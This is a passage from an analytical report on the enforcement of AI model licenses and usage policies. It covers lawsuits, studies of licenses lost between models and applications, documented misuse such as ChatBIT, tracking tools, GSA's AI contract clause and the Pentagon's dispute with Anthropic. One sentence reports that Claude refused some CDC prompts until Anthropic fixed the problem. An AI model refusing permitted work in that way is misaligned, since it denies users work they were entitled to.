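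### Lawsuits by public authorities

On August 14, 2024, San Francisco sued the operators of websites that make fake nude images. The city sought an injunction and civil penalties under California's unfair competition law. Henderson and Lemley cite the complaint, *People v. Sol Ecom*, as evidence that people had modified open-source image models to make such images.

This approach avoids most of the problems a developer would have. The city didn't need to own the model or show that the operators had accepted a license, and civil penalties don't depend on how much money the plaintiff lost. The city could therefore sue people several steps removed from the developer. But a public lawsuit requires a law against the conduct, so it doesn't help when a license bans something legal.

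Public authorities can also sue the provider. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026 over Grok's sexualized images. In its case against Harwood, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", but the attorneys general allege that the company designed it to produce nudity. If they are right, it will be harder for xAI to blame only users.

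### Precedents from software

Open-source developers have been suing over their licenses for much longer, but over different terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the defendant had copied model-railroad software without the credits and notices that its license required. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let Artifex proceed with its suit against Hancom, which had allegedly used Artifex's GPL code without sharing the source. Artifex also sold a commercial license for the same code, so the court could use the price of that license to estimate damages. AI developers don't sell licenses that permit harassment, so a court would have no comparable price to use if a user broke a ban on it.

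Neither case involved a moral restriction. Open-source cases could hardly involve one, because open-source licenses don't restrict use. Some other software licenses do contain moral restrictions. The JSON license, for example, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", but no known decision has enforced that clause.

Social media provides a closer precedent for hosted models. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Idriss Qibaa* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Meta sued a man and a company for breaching Instagram's terms by allegedly selling fake followers and offering to disable other people's accounts. This resembles a suit over a usage policy because the terms govern how people behave on a service that Meta runs. But Meta asked for a default judgment, so the case is unlikely to settle any difficult legal questions.

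### Why providers rarely sue

The simplest explanation for why providers rarely sue users is that suspending or banning an account is much cheaper. xAI told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026, and it is known to have sued only two users for misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months and is not known to have sued any users.

There is also good evidence that defendants are hard to find. Microsoft first sued unidentified defendants, and about two months later it could name four, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. xAI avoided this problem because the police had already arrested both men it sued.

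The evidence that small damages are part of the explanation is less direct. Anthropic's terms cap most damages at a year's fees, and xAI's attempt to make Harwood cover future claims suggests that xAI had no large loss of its own to claim. But both companies could still want to get an injunction or make a public example of a defendant, so small damages can't be the whole explanation.

xAI's experience suggests that bad publicity could also deter providers. Several reports on the Harwood case dwelt on xAI's own legal troubles. But xAI had an unusually bad record on the very conduct it was suing over, and a company with stronger safeguards might get more sympathetic coverage.

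The other common explanations are mostly conjecture, because companies don't usually announce why they decided against suing. Legal fees are surely a factor, but no developer has published a comparison of the cost with the likely benefit. Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers hold back because their terms might not survive in court. That would explain the lack of suits over distillation, but so would the difficulty of suing Chinese companies.

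There may also be more cases than are publicly known. Anthropic's terms require private arbitration for most disputes, which can leave no public record. Microsoft's case stayed under seal until mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

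## How often the terms are breached

Nobody has an overall breach rate. Lawsuits reveal little about how common breaches are, because developers rarely sue. Calculating a rate would require the number of forbidden uses and the number of all uses, and both are unknown for downloadable models. Someone who runs Llama on a laptop, for example, leaves no record with Meta. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that developers of such models often lack practical means to monitor or detect what people do with them.

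Hosts can see more, but they mostly publish counts of banned accounts rather than breaches. The closest figure to a breach rate is Anthropic's estimate for its election rules, which covers one app during one week.

Vague terms would make breaches hard to count even with perfect records, since two reviewers could disagree about whether a message "disparages" somebody. It can also be unclear which terms apply. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and nearly all of the Qwen models were under the Apache license. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the license nor the models' pages mention it, so a company that ignores the policy may not have broken any binding term.

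There is also no common register of breaches. Security researchers record software flaws in public databases, but a developer that learns of a license breach has no standard place to report it. Researchers have therefore measured what is public, mostly license labels and source code.

### Terms lost between models and applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face. They then parsed the code to check that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. The model's license conflicted with the repository's in 35.5 percent of the links between them (128,568 of 362,424).

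A rule engine called LicenseRec identified the conflicts. It treats a license as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and two licenses conflict if one requires something that the other forbids. To cover thousands of pairs, the researchers added the official Creative Commons rules to an existing compatibility table for open-source licenses. They then read the AI-specific licenses and encoded the restrictions and duties themselves. Most of these licenses require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different license. The engine therefore reports a conflict if a program uses a Llama model but carries only an MIT license.

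Pairs of a model under an AI-specific license and a program under a permissive one made up 84.9 percent of the conflicts, or about 30 percent of all links. Only 0.4 percent of the repositories that used a model with an AI-specific license had such a license themselves.

The result depends heavily on the compatibility table. When the researchers checked the links against two older tables, the conflict rate fell from 35.5 percent to 1.1 percent with one and 3.2 percent with the other. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably reply that tables designed for ordinary software miss the duties in AI licenses. But the 35.5 percent figure then depends largely on their own reading of those duties.

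That reading is open to dispute. A program that names a model typically downloads it from Hugging Face when it runs, so the repository may not contain the model, and the programmer's MIT license may cover only the programmer's own code. OpenRAIL-M requires people to pass on its bans when they distribute the model or offer it as a service, and a hobbyist who posts a script has arguably done neither. A company that runs the same script behind a public website is offering the model as a service, but GitHub doesn't show who is doing that. The figure is therefore better evidence that later users may not see the restrictions than that a third of these links breach a license.

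*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licenses carried over in only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, has a license with use restrictions, but of the 321 applications built on it that had a recognized license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's license.

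The follow-up covers only models that declare their training data (7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face), so its survival rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.4 percent. It also tracks license labels, not the full text of licenses. BigCode lets developers substitute similar restrictions of their own, so the follow-up would miss an application that put those restrictions in its terms of service.

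### Terms lost between models and their derivatives

The case for a breach is stronger when somebody modifies a restricted model and publishes the new weights, because that is clearly distribution. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined families of models descended from one another on Hugging Face. It found that Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL licenses appear mostly near the start of these family lines and more permissive licenses appear further down, even where the change might violate the original terms.

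Missing license labels make this drift hard to measure. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that 188,976 of 317,133 language models declared no license. They trained a classifier to guess the missing licenses from each model's tags and its configuration file, which lists the technical settings needed to load it. They then traced models from parent to child and recorded every distinct sequence of licenses, such as Llama 3 followed by Apache.

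Based on declared licenses alone, 87 of 250 sequences (34.8 percent) contained a conflict. With the guesses added, 154 of 419 did (36.8 percent). In both cases, 5.3 percent of the conflicts came from a switch from a RAIL license to another type, and 19.3 percent came from a switch from a Llama or Gemma license to a non-AI license.

The 5.3 percent is a share of the conflicts the researchers recorded, not the share of RAIL models that lost their restrictions. They counted each sequence once, no matter how many models followed it. The study therefore shows that RAIL terms get lost in derivatives, but not how often.

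The classifier's guesses at missing licenses add little to the evidence of breaches. In a test, the classifier identified 74.2 percent of licenses correctly, and even a correct guess only predicts what a developer would have declared. If a derivative of a RAIL model has no license, its developer has already failed to label the restrictions, whatever the classifier predicts.

### Carelessness or evasion

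People might drop use restrictions to escape them, or because they pay little attention to licenses. One way to tell which is to look at licenses without use restrictions, which give people little to escape.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started with 124,278 chains of datasets, models and applications and selected the 28,724 in which all three carried an MIT, Apache or BSD label. People who share copies under these licenses must include the license text and preserve copyright notices. The researchers scanned each project's files for both.

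| | Number checked | Had the full license text | Had the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Only seven of the 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organizations had both a license text and a copyright notice. Even when a model had both, applications rarely passed on its copyright notice, doing so in 121 of 2,104 links between models and applications (5.75 percent). The scan covered only files with likely names, so it probably missed some license texts, but a check against full scans suggested that it found most of them.

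This audit covers licenses without use restrictions, so it can't measure how often such restrictions are dropped. But its results suggest that carelessness explains much of the loss under licenses that do have them. Developers on Hugging Face usually choose a license by filling in a field on the model's page, and many never upload the license text. Complying with a flow-down clause, which requires developers to pass use restrictions on to later users, takes considerably more work.

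Developers also seem unsure what the newer licenses mean. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) read samples of online discussions about licensing. On models' pages, 21.1 percent of the discussions were questions about what a license allowed, compared with 3.6 percent for ordinary code repositories. Half of the discussions about models were still open when the researchers collected them.

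Wang and colleagues also found a conflict in 52 percent of the supply chains they studied, but that figure includes missing licenses and mismatches between MIT and Apache, which have nothing to do with forbidden uses. The developers' responses are more informative. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of publication. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses. The developers responsible for the other 49 may have disagreed or not answered.

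### Code that appears to break the bans

None of these license studies observed a forbidden use. A student who republishes a Llama model under the Apache license and writes poems with it has dropped Meta's terms but has done nothing on Meta's list of banned uses. Every scan would miss someone who used the model for stalking, which is banned, if they kept the license file in place.

In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring use by examining what programs do with a model's answers. They chose 16 keywords, such as "healthcare" and "drones", based on the European Union AI Act's description of high-risk systems, and found 12,523 Python projects on GitHub under related topics. They then read the documentation and code of the 173 projects that depended on Hugging Face's main software library.

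In 45 of these projects, the model's output drove a decision. Nine had a person approve or finalize the decision, as in a medical program that pauses until a professional confirms the diagnosis. The other 36 had no such step, including one that sends a car's sensor data to a model and applies the throttle and brakes according to the answer.

The researchers then compared the terms of the models each project used with the project's subject, its degree of automation and any checks on its output. They judged that 25 of the 45 projects, or 56 percent, potentially violated those terms. Some projects used several models, so the numbers below add up to more than 25.

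| Model family | Term that the projects may have broken | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | No automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review | 14 |
| Llama | No unlicensed practice of a profession, such as medicine or finance | 6 |
| Gemini | Do not rely on the service for professional advice | 5 |
| Qwen | No tailored professional advice or automated decisions affecting a person's rights | 4 |
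| Gemma | No illegal or unlicensed practice of a profession | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Do not treat the output as professional advice | 1 |

The text of the paper attributes all of these potential violations to proprietary models, although four of the six families have downloadable weights.

The GPT cases are the most convincing, because the code can show that a program acts without waiting for anyone's approval, though a person may still review the decisions outside the software. The Llama cases depend on who runs the program, since a licensed doctor who runs it isn't practicing without a license. The Gemini and DeepSeek terms warn people not to rely on the answers, and it isn't obvious that building an application breaches such a warning. Twenty of the 45 projects only make recommendations, which users may ignore. Code on GitHub also doesn't prove that anyone has used it with real patients or on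 real roads.

The 56 percent figure also can't be applied to AI software in general. The researchers looked where the rules are strictest and checked only the 45 projects that let a model drive decisions. If the other 128 projects all complied, the breach rate across the 173 would be 14 percent. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 69 percent. Arshid and colleagues call their study preliminary and warn that it may not generalize to commercial applications, most of which outsiders can't inspect.

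### Documented forbidden uses

The best-known forbidden use of a downloadable model is ChatBIT, a Chinese military tool built on Llama. Six researchers from three institutions described it in a paper in June 2024, and Reuters reported on it that November. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers adapted Llama 2 13B, an older and fairly small model, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Ghanaian Times version of the Reuters story.

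SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) pointed out that Meta's terms did not allow military applications. Building a military tool therefore appears to breach them, whether or not the army ever used it. Reuters described the applications as "potential", so the story is evidence of development, not of use in the field.

Meta could not take back weights it had already published. That month, it loosened its policy to let US government agencies use Llama. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, cites this as a case of a company appearing to set aside its ethical principles.

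The change also makes breaches harder to identify. Meta's published policy for Llama 4 still bans military use, so an outsider who finds an American military project running Llama can't tell from the policy whether Meta has given permission.

Other cases involving downloadable models have come to light through lawsuits, including San Francisco's suit over fake nude images and the class action against xAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Both suits rest on allegations, and the plaintiffs don't need to prove that anyone broke a license.

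The record since 2025 is fuller for hosted models. It includes the fake dating apps and systems for identifying dissidents that Anthropic described in 2026, and the cases of two men xAI has sued over images made with Grok. This doesn't show that people misuse hosted models more often. Anthropic could investigate its own customers' accounts, whereas ChatBIT became known because its creators published a paper about it. A more secretive group could run the same model on its own computers without giving outsiders any reason to suspect it.

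### What tracking tools could see

McDuff and colleagues argued in 2025 that the tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions are "severely lacking" and that developers need new ones. Open-source projects find license violations through automated code scanning, manual review and community reports. McDuff and colleagues expect these methods to help with AI licenses too, but a scanner is better at detecting that a program contains a restricted model than at identifying what the program is for.

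They suggest adding two technical methods, fingerprinting and watermarking, to help trace what happens to a model. A fingerprint is a hidden trait, such as a secret response to a secret prompt, that identifies a model even after somebody has modified and renamed it. A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that readers don't notice but a detector can find.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
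|---|---|---|
| Automated code scanning | Public programs that use a restricted model, and whether they include its terms | Private code, and the purpose of most programs |
| Manual code review | What a program does with the model's answers | Who runs it, and whether a person checks the results |
| Community reports | Harm that a victim or colleague notices | Misuse that nobody notices, and often which model was responsible |
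| Fingerprints | That a renamed or relicensed model descends from a restricted one | What people use it for, and any model that investigators can't test |
| Watermarks | That a particular model produced a text or image | Output that stays private, and output from which the user has removed the mark |

Fingerprints would help most with derivatives that have lost the original model's license. A developer could test a suspicious model on Hugging Face and ask the site to restore the missing terms. Fingerprints would have added little in the ChatBIT case, because the researchers had already named Llama in their paper. A watermark might link a harasser's message to a model, but it wouldn't identify the sender. A harasser who runs the weights also controls the software that generates the text, so they could avoid some watermarks.

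McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that even if a developer could trace a model and its output perfectly, there is little infrastructure for identifying violations. They propose public forums where people could report suspected breaches and have them escalated. The forums would particularly help universities and small companies, which can't afford to monitor their models themselves. They would also be a step toward a common register, though the number of reports would depend on how many people knew about the forums as well as how many breaches occurred.

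To observe directly how people use a downloaded model, a developer would need software that sent their requests back from their own computers. A hospital that downloaded a model to keep patient records private would have good reason to refuse such software, and a criminal could disable it. McDuff and colleagues think that without workable tracking, developers may try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks. That could stop some misuse without anyone having to detect it, but anyone with the weights can try to train the abilities back in.

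## How federal procurement clauses treat vendors' terms

When a federal agency buys an AI model, procurement rules determine which of the developer's terms enter the contract and which other documents outrank them. An ordinary business customer accepts the developer's terms, so a ban that binds a private company might not bind an agency.

Many agencies buy software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices and terms for the rest of the government. In October 2026, GSA expanded a deal that gives agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude usage, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. A GSA contract clause written specifically for AI, 552.239-7001, took effect that month. Its first public draft would have overridden most vendor restrictions on lawful government use. The final version appears to preserve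 more of them, though it makes them harder to enforce.

### What happens to a vendor's standard terms

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long required agencies to accept the licenses that software companies offer the public, if those licenses comply with federal law and meet the agency's needs. A vendor's usage policy can therefore become part of a federal contract along with its other terms.

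The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause for commercial purchases voids any open-ended promise to cover a vendor's losses. Anthropic's commercial terms include such a promise from business customers, which a federal agency can't make.

GSA's version of the standard clause, numbered 552.212-4, voids more of a vendor's terms. As GSA adopted it in 2018, it applies federal instead of state law, generally rules out binding arbitration and prevents a vendor from making material changes to its terms without the government's agreement. It also prevents a vendor from suspending an agency's access or closing its account, the remedy providers use most, except as the contract allows. A vendor that thinks the agency has broken its terms must keep performing while it pursues a claim.

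The same clause ranks the parts of the contract in case they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services, which describes what the agency is buying, comes first, and the software license ranks below it. If the schedule calls for a model that analyzes satellite images for the military and the license forbids military use, the schedule takes precedence. If the two don't conflict, the license applies as written.

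The White House Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to favor American AI, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. These instructions mostly concern data and competition, and they don't settle whether a vendor may forbid an agency to do something lawful. GSA tried to settle that question a year later.

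### "Any lawful Government purpose"

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on March 6, 2026. The draft required an "irrevocable" license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

By its own wording, the draft was part of the schedule, which put it at the top of the ranking. It would have overridden any conflicting terms from the contractor or the model's supplier. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it would have overridden even terms the government had already accepted.

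Suppose a customs agency buys Claude to translate shipping documents and later wants it to suggest which importers to investigate. Anthropic's public policy forbids using Claude to suggest law enforcement decisions. If the new use was lawful, the March license would have covered it, and the clause would have overridden Anthropic's conflicting ban.

The draft resembled the "any lawful use" language the Pentagon ordered for its own AI contracts in January. It came out shortly after the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked the two at the time.

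The March draft left vendors some room to keep their restrictions. It did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor might have had to switch off a filter that blocked the customs agency's request, but the draft provided no clear remedy if the model itself had been trained to refuse. The draft also let the agency and the contractor revise the license for a particular order, including the rule against refusals, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have restored its ban for that order.

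The draft didn't define a lawful government purpose either. Venable asked in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) what would happen if a contractor disagreed with the government about what was lawful. It also questioned GSA's authority, because the FAR requires contracting officers to get a waiver before adding terms that depart from customary commercial practice.

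Contractors that sell another company's model had a more basic problem. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a contractor that gets its model under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. GSA could make the contractor promise that the clause would prevail over the provider's terms, but the provider hadn't signed the federal contract. The provider could still cut off the contractor for breaking its usage policy, and the contractor would then be in breach of its promise to GSA.

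### The June retreat

Companies quickly objected to the unlimited license, the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign components and GSA's informal way of making rules. GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and published a new draft on June 17.

Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that the revised clause dropped both the lawful-purpose license and the rule against refusals. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfill it. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license.

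Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft kept the rule against refusals. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, told contractors that it did. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), agrees with Jenner & Block that GSA had removed the rule. The two firms are probably right, because the qualification that Ramsden and Loring quote, about not having to retrain the model, comes from the March draft.

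The June draft would have reversed the result for the customs agency. An order for translation gave the agency no right to use Claude for choosing whom to investigate, so Anthropic's ban did not conflict with the order and could remain in force. If the agency had ordered Claude specifically for that purpose, the ban would have conflicted with the order. Anthropic would then have had to refuse the order, negotiate an exception to its policy or sell something it forbade the agency to use.

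The June draft was milder in other respects, but it kept the rule that the clause prevails over conflicting terms and dropped the freedom to revise the license for individual orders. The contracting officer had to authorize any adjustment in writing.

### When a use restriction conflicts with the final clause

GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause at the end of September, and the clause took effect on October 19. It prevails over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service, click-through agreements and other commercial agreements, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA also stated what the clause will not replace, so whether a vendor's ban on a particular use still applies depends on that wording as well as on whether the ban conflicts with the clause.

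A use restriction conflicts with the clause only if it contradicts something in the clause; limiting what the government can do is not enough. The lawful-purpose license in the March text contradicted any ban on a lawful use, because it gave the government a right to every lawful use. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the main changes between the June and final texts, and the return of that license is not among them. If the license is still tied to the work ordered, a ban on surveillance would remain valid in a contract for summarizing public comments. The same ban would be vulnerable in a contract for surveillance, mainly because it would contradict the order itself.

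Other vendor terms conflict more directly with GSA's clause. OpenAI's usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", but the clause reserves the government's right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. An agency buying an OpenAI model under the clause could run these tests despite the usage policy. The technology writer Law Zava notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) that the tests cover the system in the form that government users have. The clause also requires the contractor to make best efforts to supply the testing tools.

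A vendor may keep some restrictions in its terms but lose the means of enforcing them. GSA's drafts limited the human access to government data that providers rely on to investigate misuse, and the March version allowed it only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The final clause also protects "Government Usage Context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A provider might notice from such records that the customs agency had moved from translation to investigations, but the definition is meant to cover this kind of inference.

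The agency, by contrast, can see its own use well. For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the system's actions, the sources the model retrieved and any access by human reviewers, to the extent that the system records them. An inspector general could use these records to find a breach of the vendor's terms, but the vendor would have to rely on the agency to report it.

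### What the clause demands of vendors

Most of GSA's clause imposes use restrictions on vendors, limiting what they may do with the government's data. Both drafts gave the government ownership of what its employees type into a model and what the model produces. They barred vendors from using this data to train models for other customers or to guide their own marketing and sales. Ramsden and Loring expected the major AI providers' standard terms to conflict with the clause mainly over data rules like these.

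At the end of the contract, the vendor must delete the government's data and anything custom-built from it, including fine-tuned weights, backups and caches, and document the deletion. It must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. Although the government first tried to forbid refusals based on a vendor's policies, the vendor also has seven days to report a change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful.

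GSA imposes these duties on the contractor, and they flow down to the subcontractors that supply it. The bans in a RAIL license pass in the opposite direction, from a model's developer to the people who receive the model. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The June draft assigned separate duties to four roles in the supply chain, including the model's developer.

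This made little sense for open-weight models, because a company that publishes weights may never learn that a federal contractor has downloaded them, let alone sign an agreement about it. PSC called these duties unworkable, and Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this argument. Under the final clause, a supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. A contractor that runs Llama on its own servers would probably have no duties to pass on to Meta, but one that sends government data to a hosted model would have to pass duties on to the host.

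GSA also excused contractors from passing its rules on foreign ownership and control down to providers of open-source components and of fully open models, meaning models whose weights, code and training data are all published. The exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are published.

| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | A contractor provides AI or uses it on a GSA contract | A language model processes government data, even inside the contractor's own tools | The government buys a product with a language model as a material feature, and its data passes through the model |
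| Companies covered besides the contractor | Any provider of the AI system | Four defined roles, including developers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
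| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

### What remains of the "unbiased AI principles"

A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires agencies to buy only language models that follow its "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft turned these principles into contract terms. It required models to be truthful and nonpartisan and barred them from favoring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The June draft removed that example but made the duty stricter by requiring contractors to ensure compliance instead of making commercial efforts toward it.

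Industry and civil-liberties groups both disliked this part. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn made the principles a key concern in a joint letter.

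In the final text, GSA cut the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and indicate uncertainty. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change and thought the earlier requirement was technically and contractually unworkable.

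Agencies can still ask for documents and testing methods related to the principles, and can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the EFF supported testing for bias but objected that nobody can know what counts as ideological. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought an official could still use the vaguer wording to pressure a vendor, though with less room than before.

That worry is reasonable because the government has the right to suspend a model at any time. An agency that dislikes a vendor's answers or usage policy can stop using the product without proving a violation. GSA's standard terms give the vendor no equivalent right to stop serving an agency whose conduct it dislikes.

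### A policy waiting to become a regulation

GSA adopted the clause through a class deviation, an instruction to its purchasing staff to depart from the published regulations, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking. The deviation applies until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and contracting officers may choose to add the clause to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include the clause in a November 6 update of its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from.

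Formal rulemaking had not begun when Zava wrote about the clause on November 27. That process would include another round of public comment, so companies can still try to change the clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in October that several parts of it could keep technology companies out of the federal market.

There is no known government-wide equivalent. In late October, industry and legal experts were urging the FAR Council, which writes purchasing rules for most federal agencies, to set standards for AI in procurement, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Until it does, the same use restriction can bind one agency and not another, depending on which contract each used to buy the model.

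## Pentagon contracts: named prohibitions and "all lawful uses"

In June 2026, GSA dropped its demand for a license covering "any lawful Government purpose", but the Department of War kept a similar demand in its own AI contracts. It wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the customer do anything the law permits. Anthropic refused, wanting to keep two named prohibitions, which are terms that ban a specified use whether or not the law allows it. OpenAI accepted the clause with additions.

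### What Anthropic's defense terms allowed

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans applied even to lawful uses. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original contract had no clause permitting all lawful uses, and that such explicit wording is unusual in defense contracts.

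For commercial customers, Anthropic backs up its policy with training and automated safeguards that sometimes intervene. These measures can hinder government users. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called a "purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

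### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to stop accepting such limits. He wrote in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract to buy AI services.

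Hegseth argued in the memorandum that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably behave as people intend. He also asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The order left existing law in place but did not let vendors add further restrictions.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

The department had made this demand of Anthropic before Hegseth signed the memorandum. In fall 2025 the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not the two named prohibitions. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael,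 the under secretary for research and engineering.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, so better models could eventually weaken it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted.

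Better models would strengthen the objection to surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

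The department mainly objected to a private company having a say in military decisions. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But he said the department had other vendors, who had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and on an "approval role" in operations, which would expose the military to significant risk.

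Michael based the claim about an approval role on a December 4 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies, and Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

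Both accounts could be accurate. A vendor that can waive a ban may have to decide during a battle whether to waive it. Even a ban without exceptions needs interpreting. If a drone lost contact with its operator and completed an attack on its own, the vendor and the department might disagree about whether that was autonomous warfare. The department could have gone ahead without calling, since Anthropic had no means of stopping it, but it would have risked a dispute with a supplier it depended on.

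Hegseth ended the February meeting by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the department was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and also to treat Claude as essential to it. He acknowledged that the department could choose another contractor, and offered to help with a handover. O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks. The next day, the administration moved to exclude it from federal work.

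### OpenAI's clause, sentence by sentence

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department on February 27 and published part of the text the next day. The clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" but requires that use be consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department sets its own operational requirements, and the published text does not identify the protocols.

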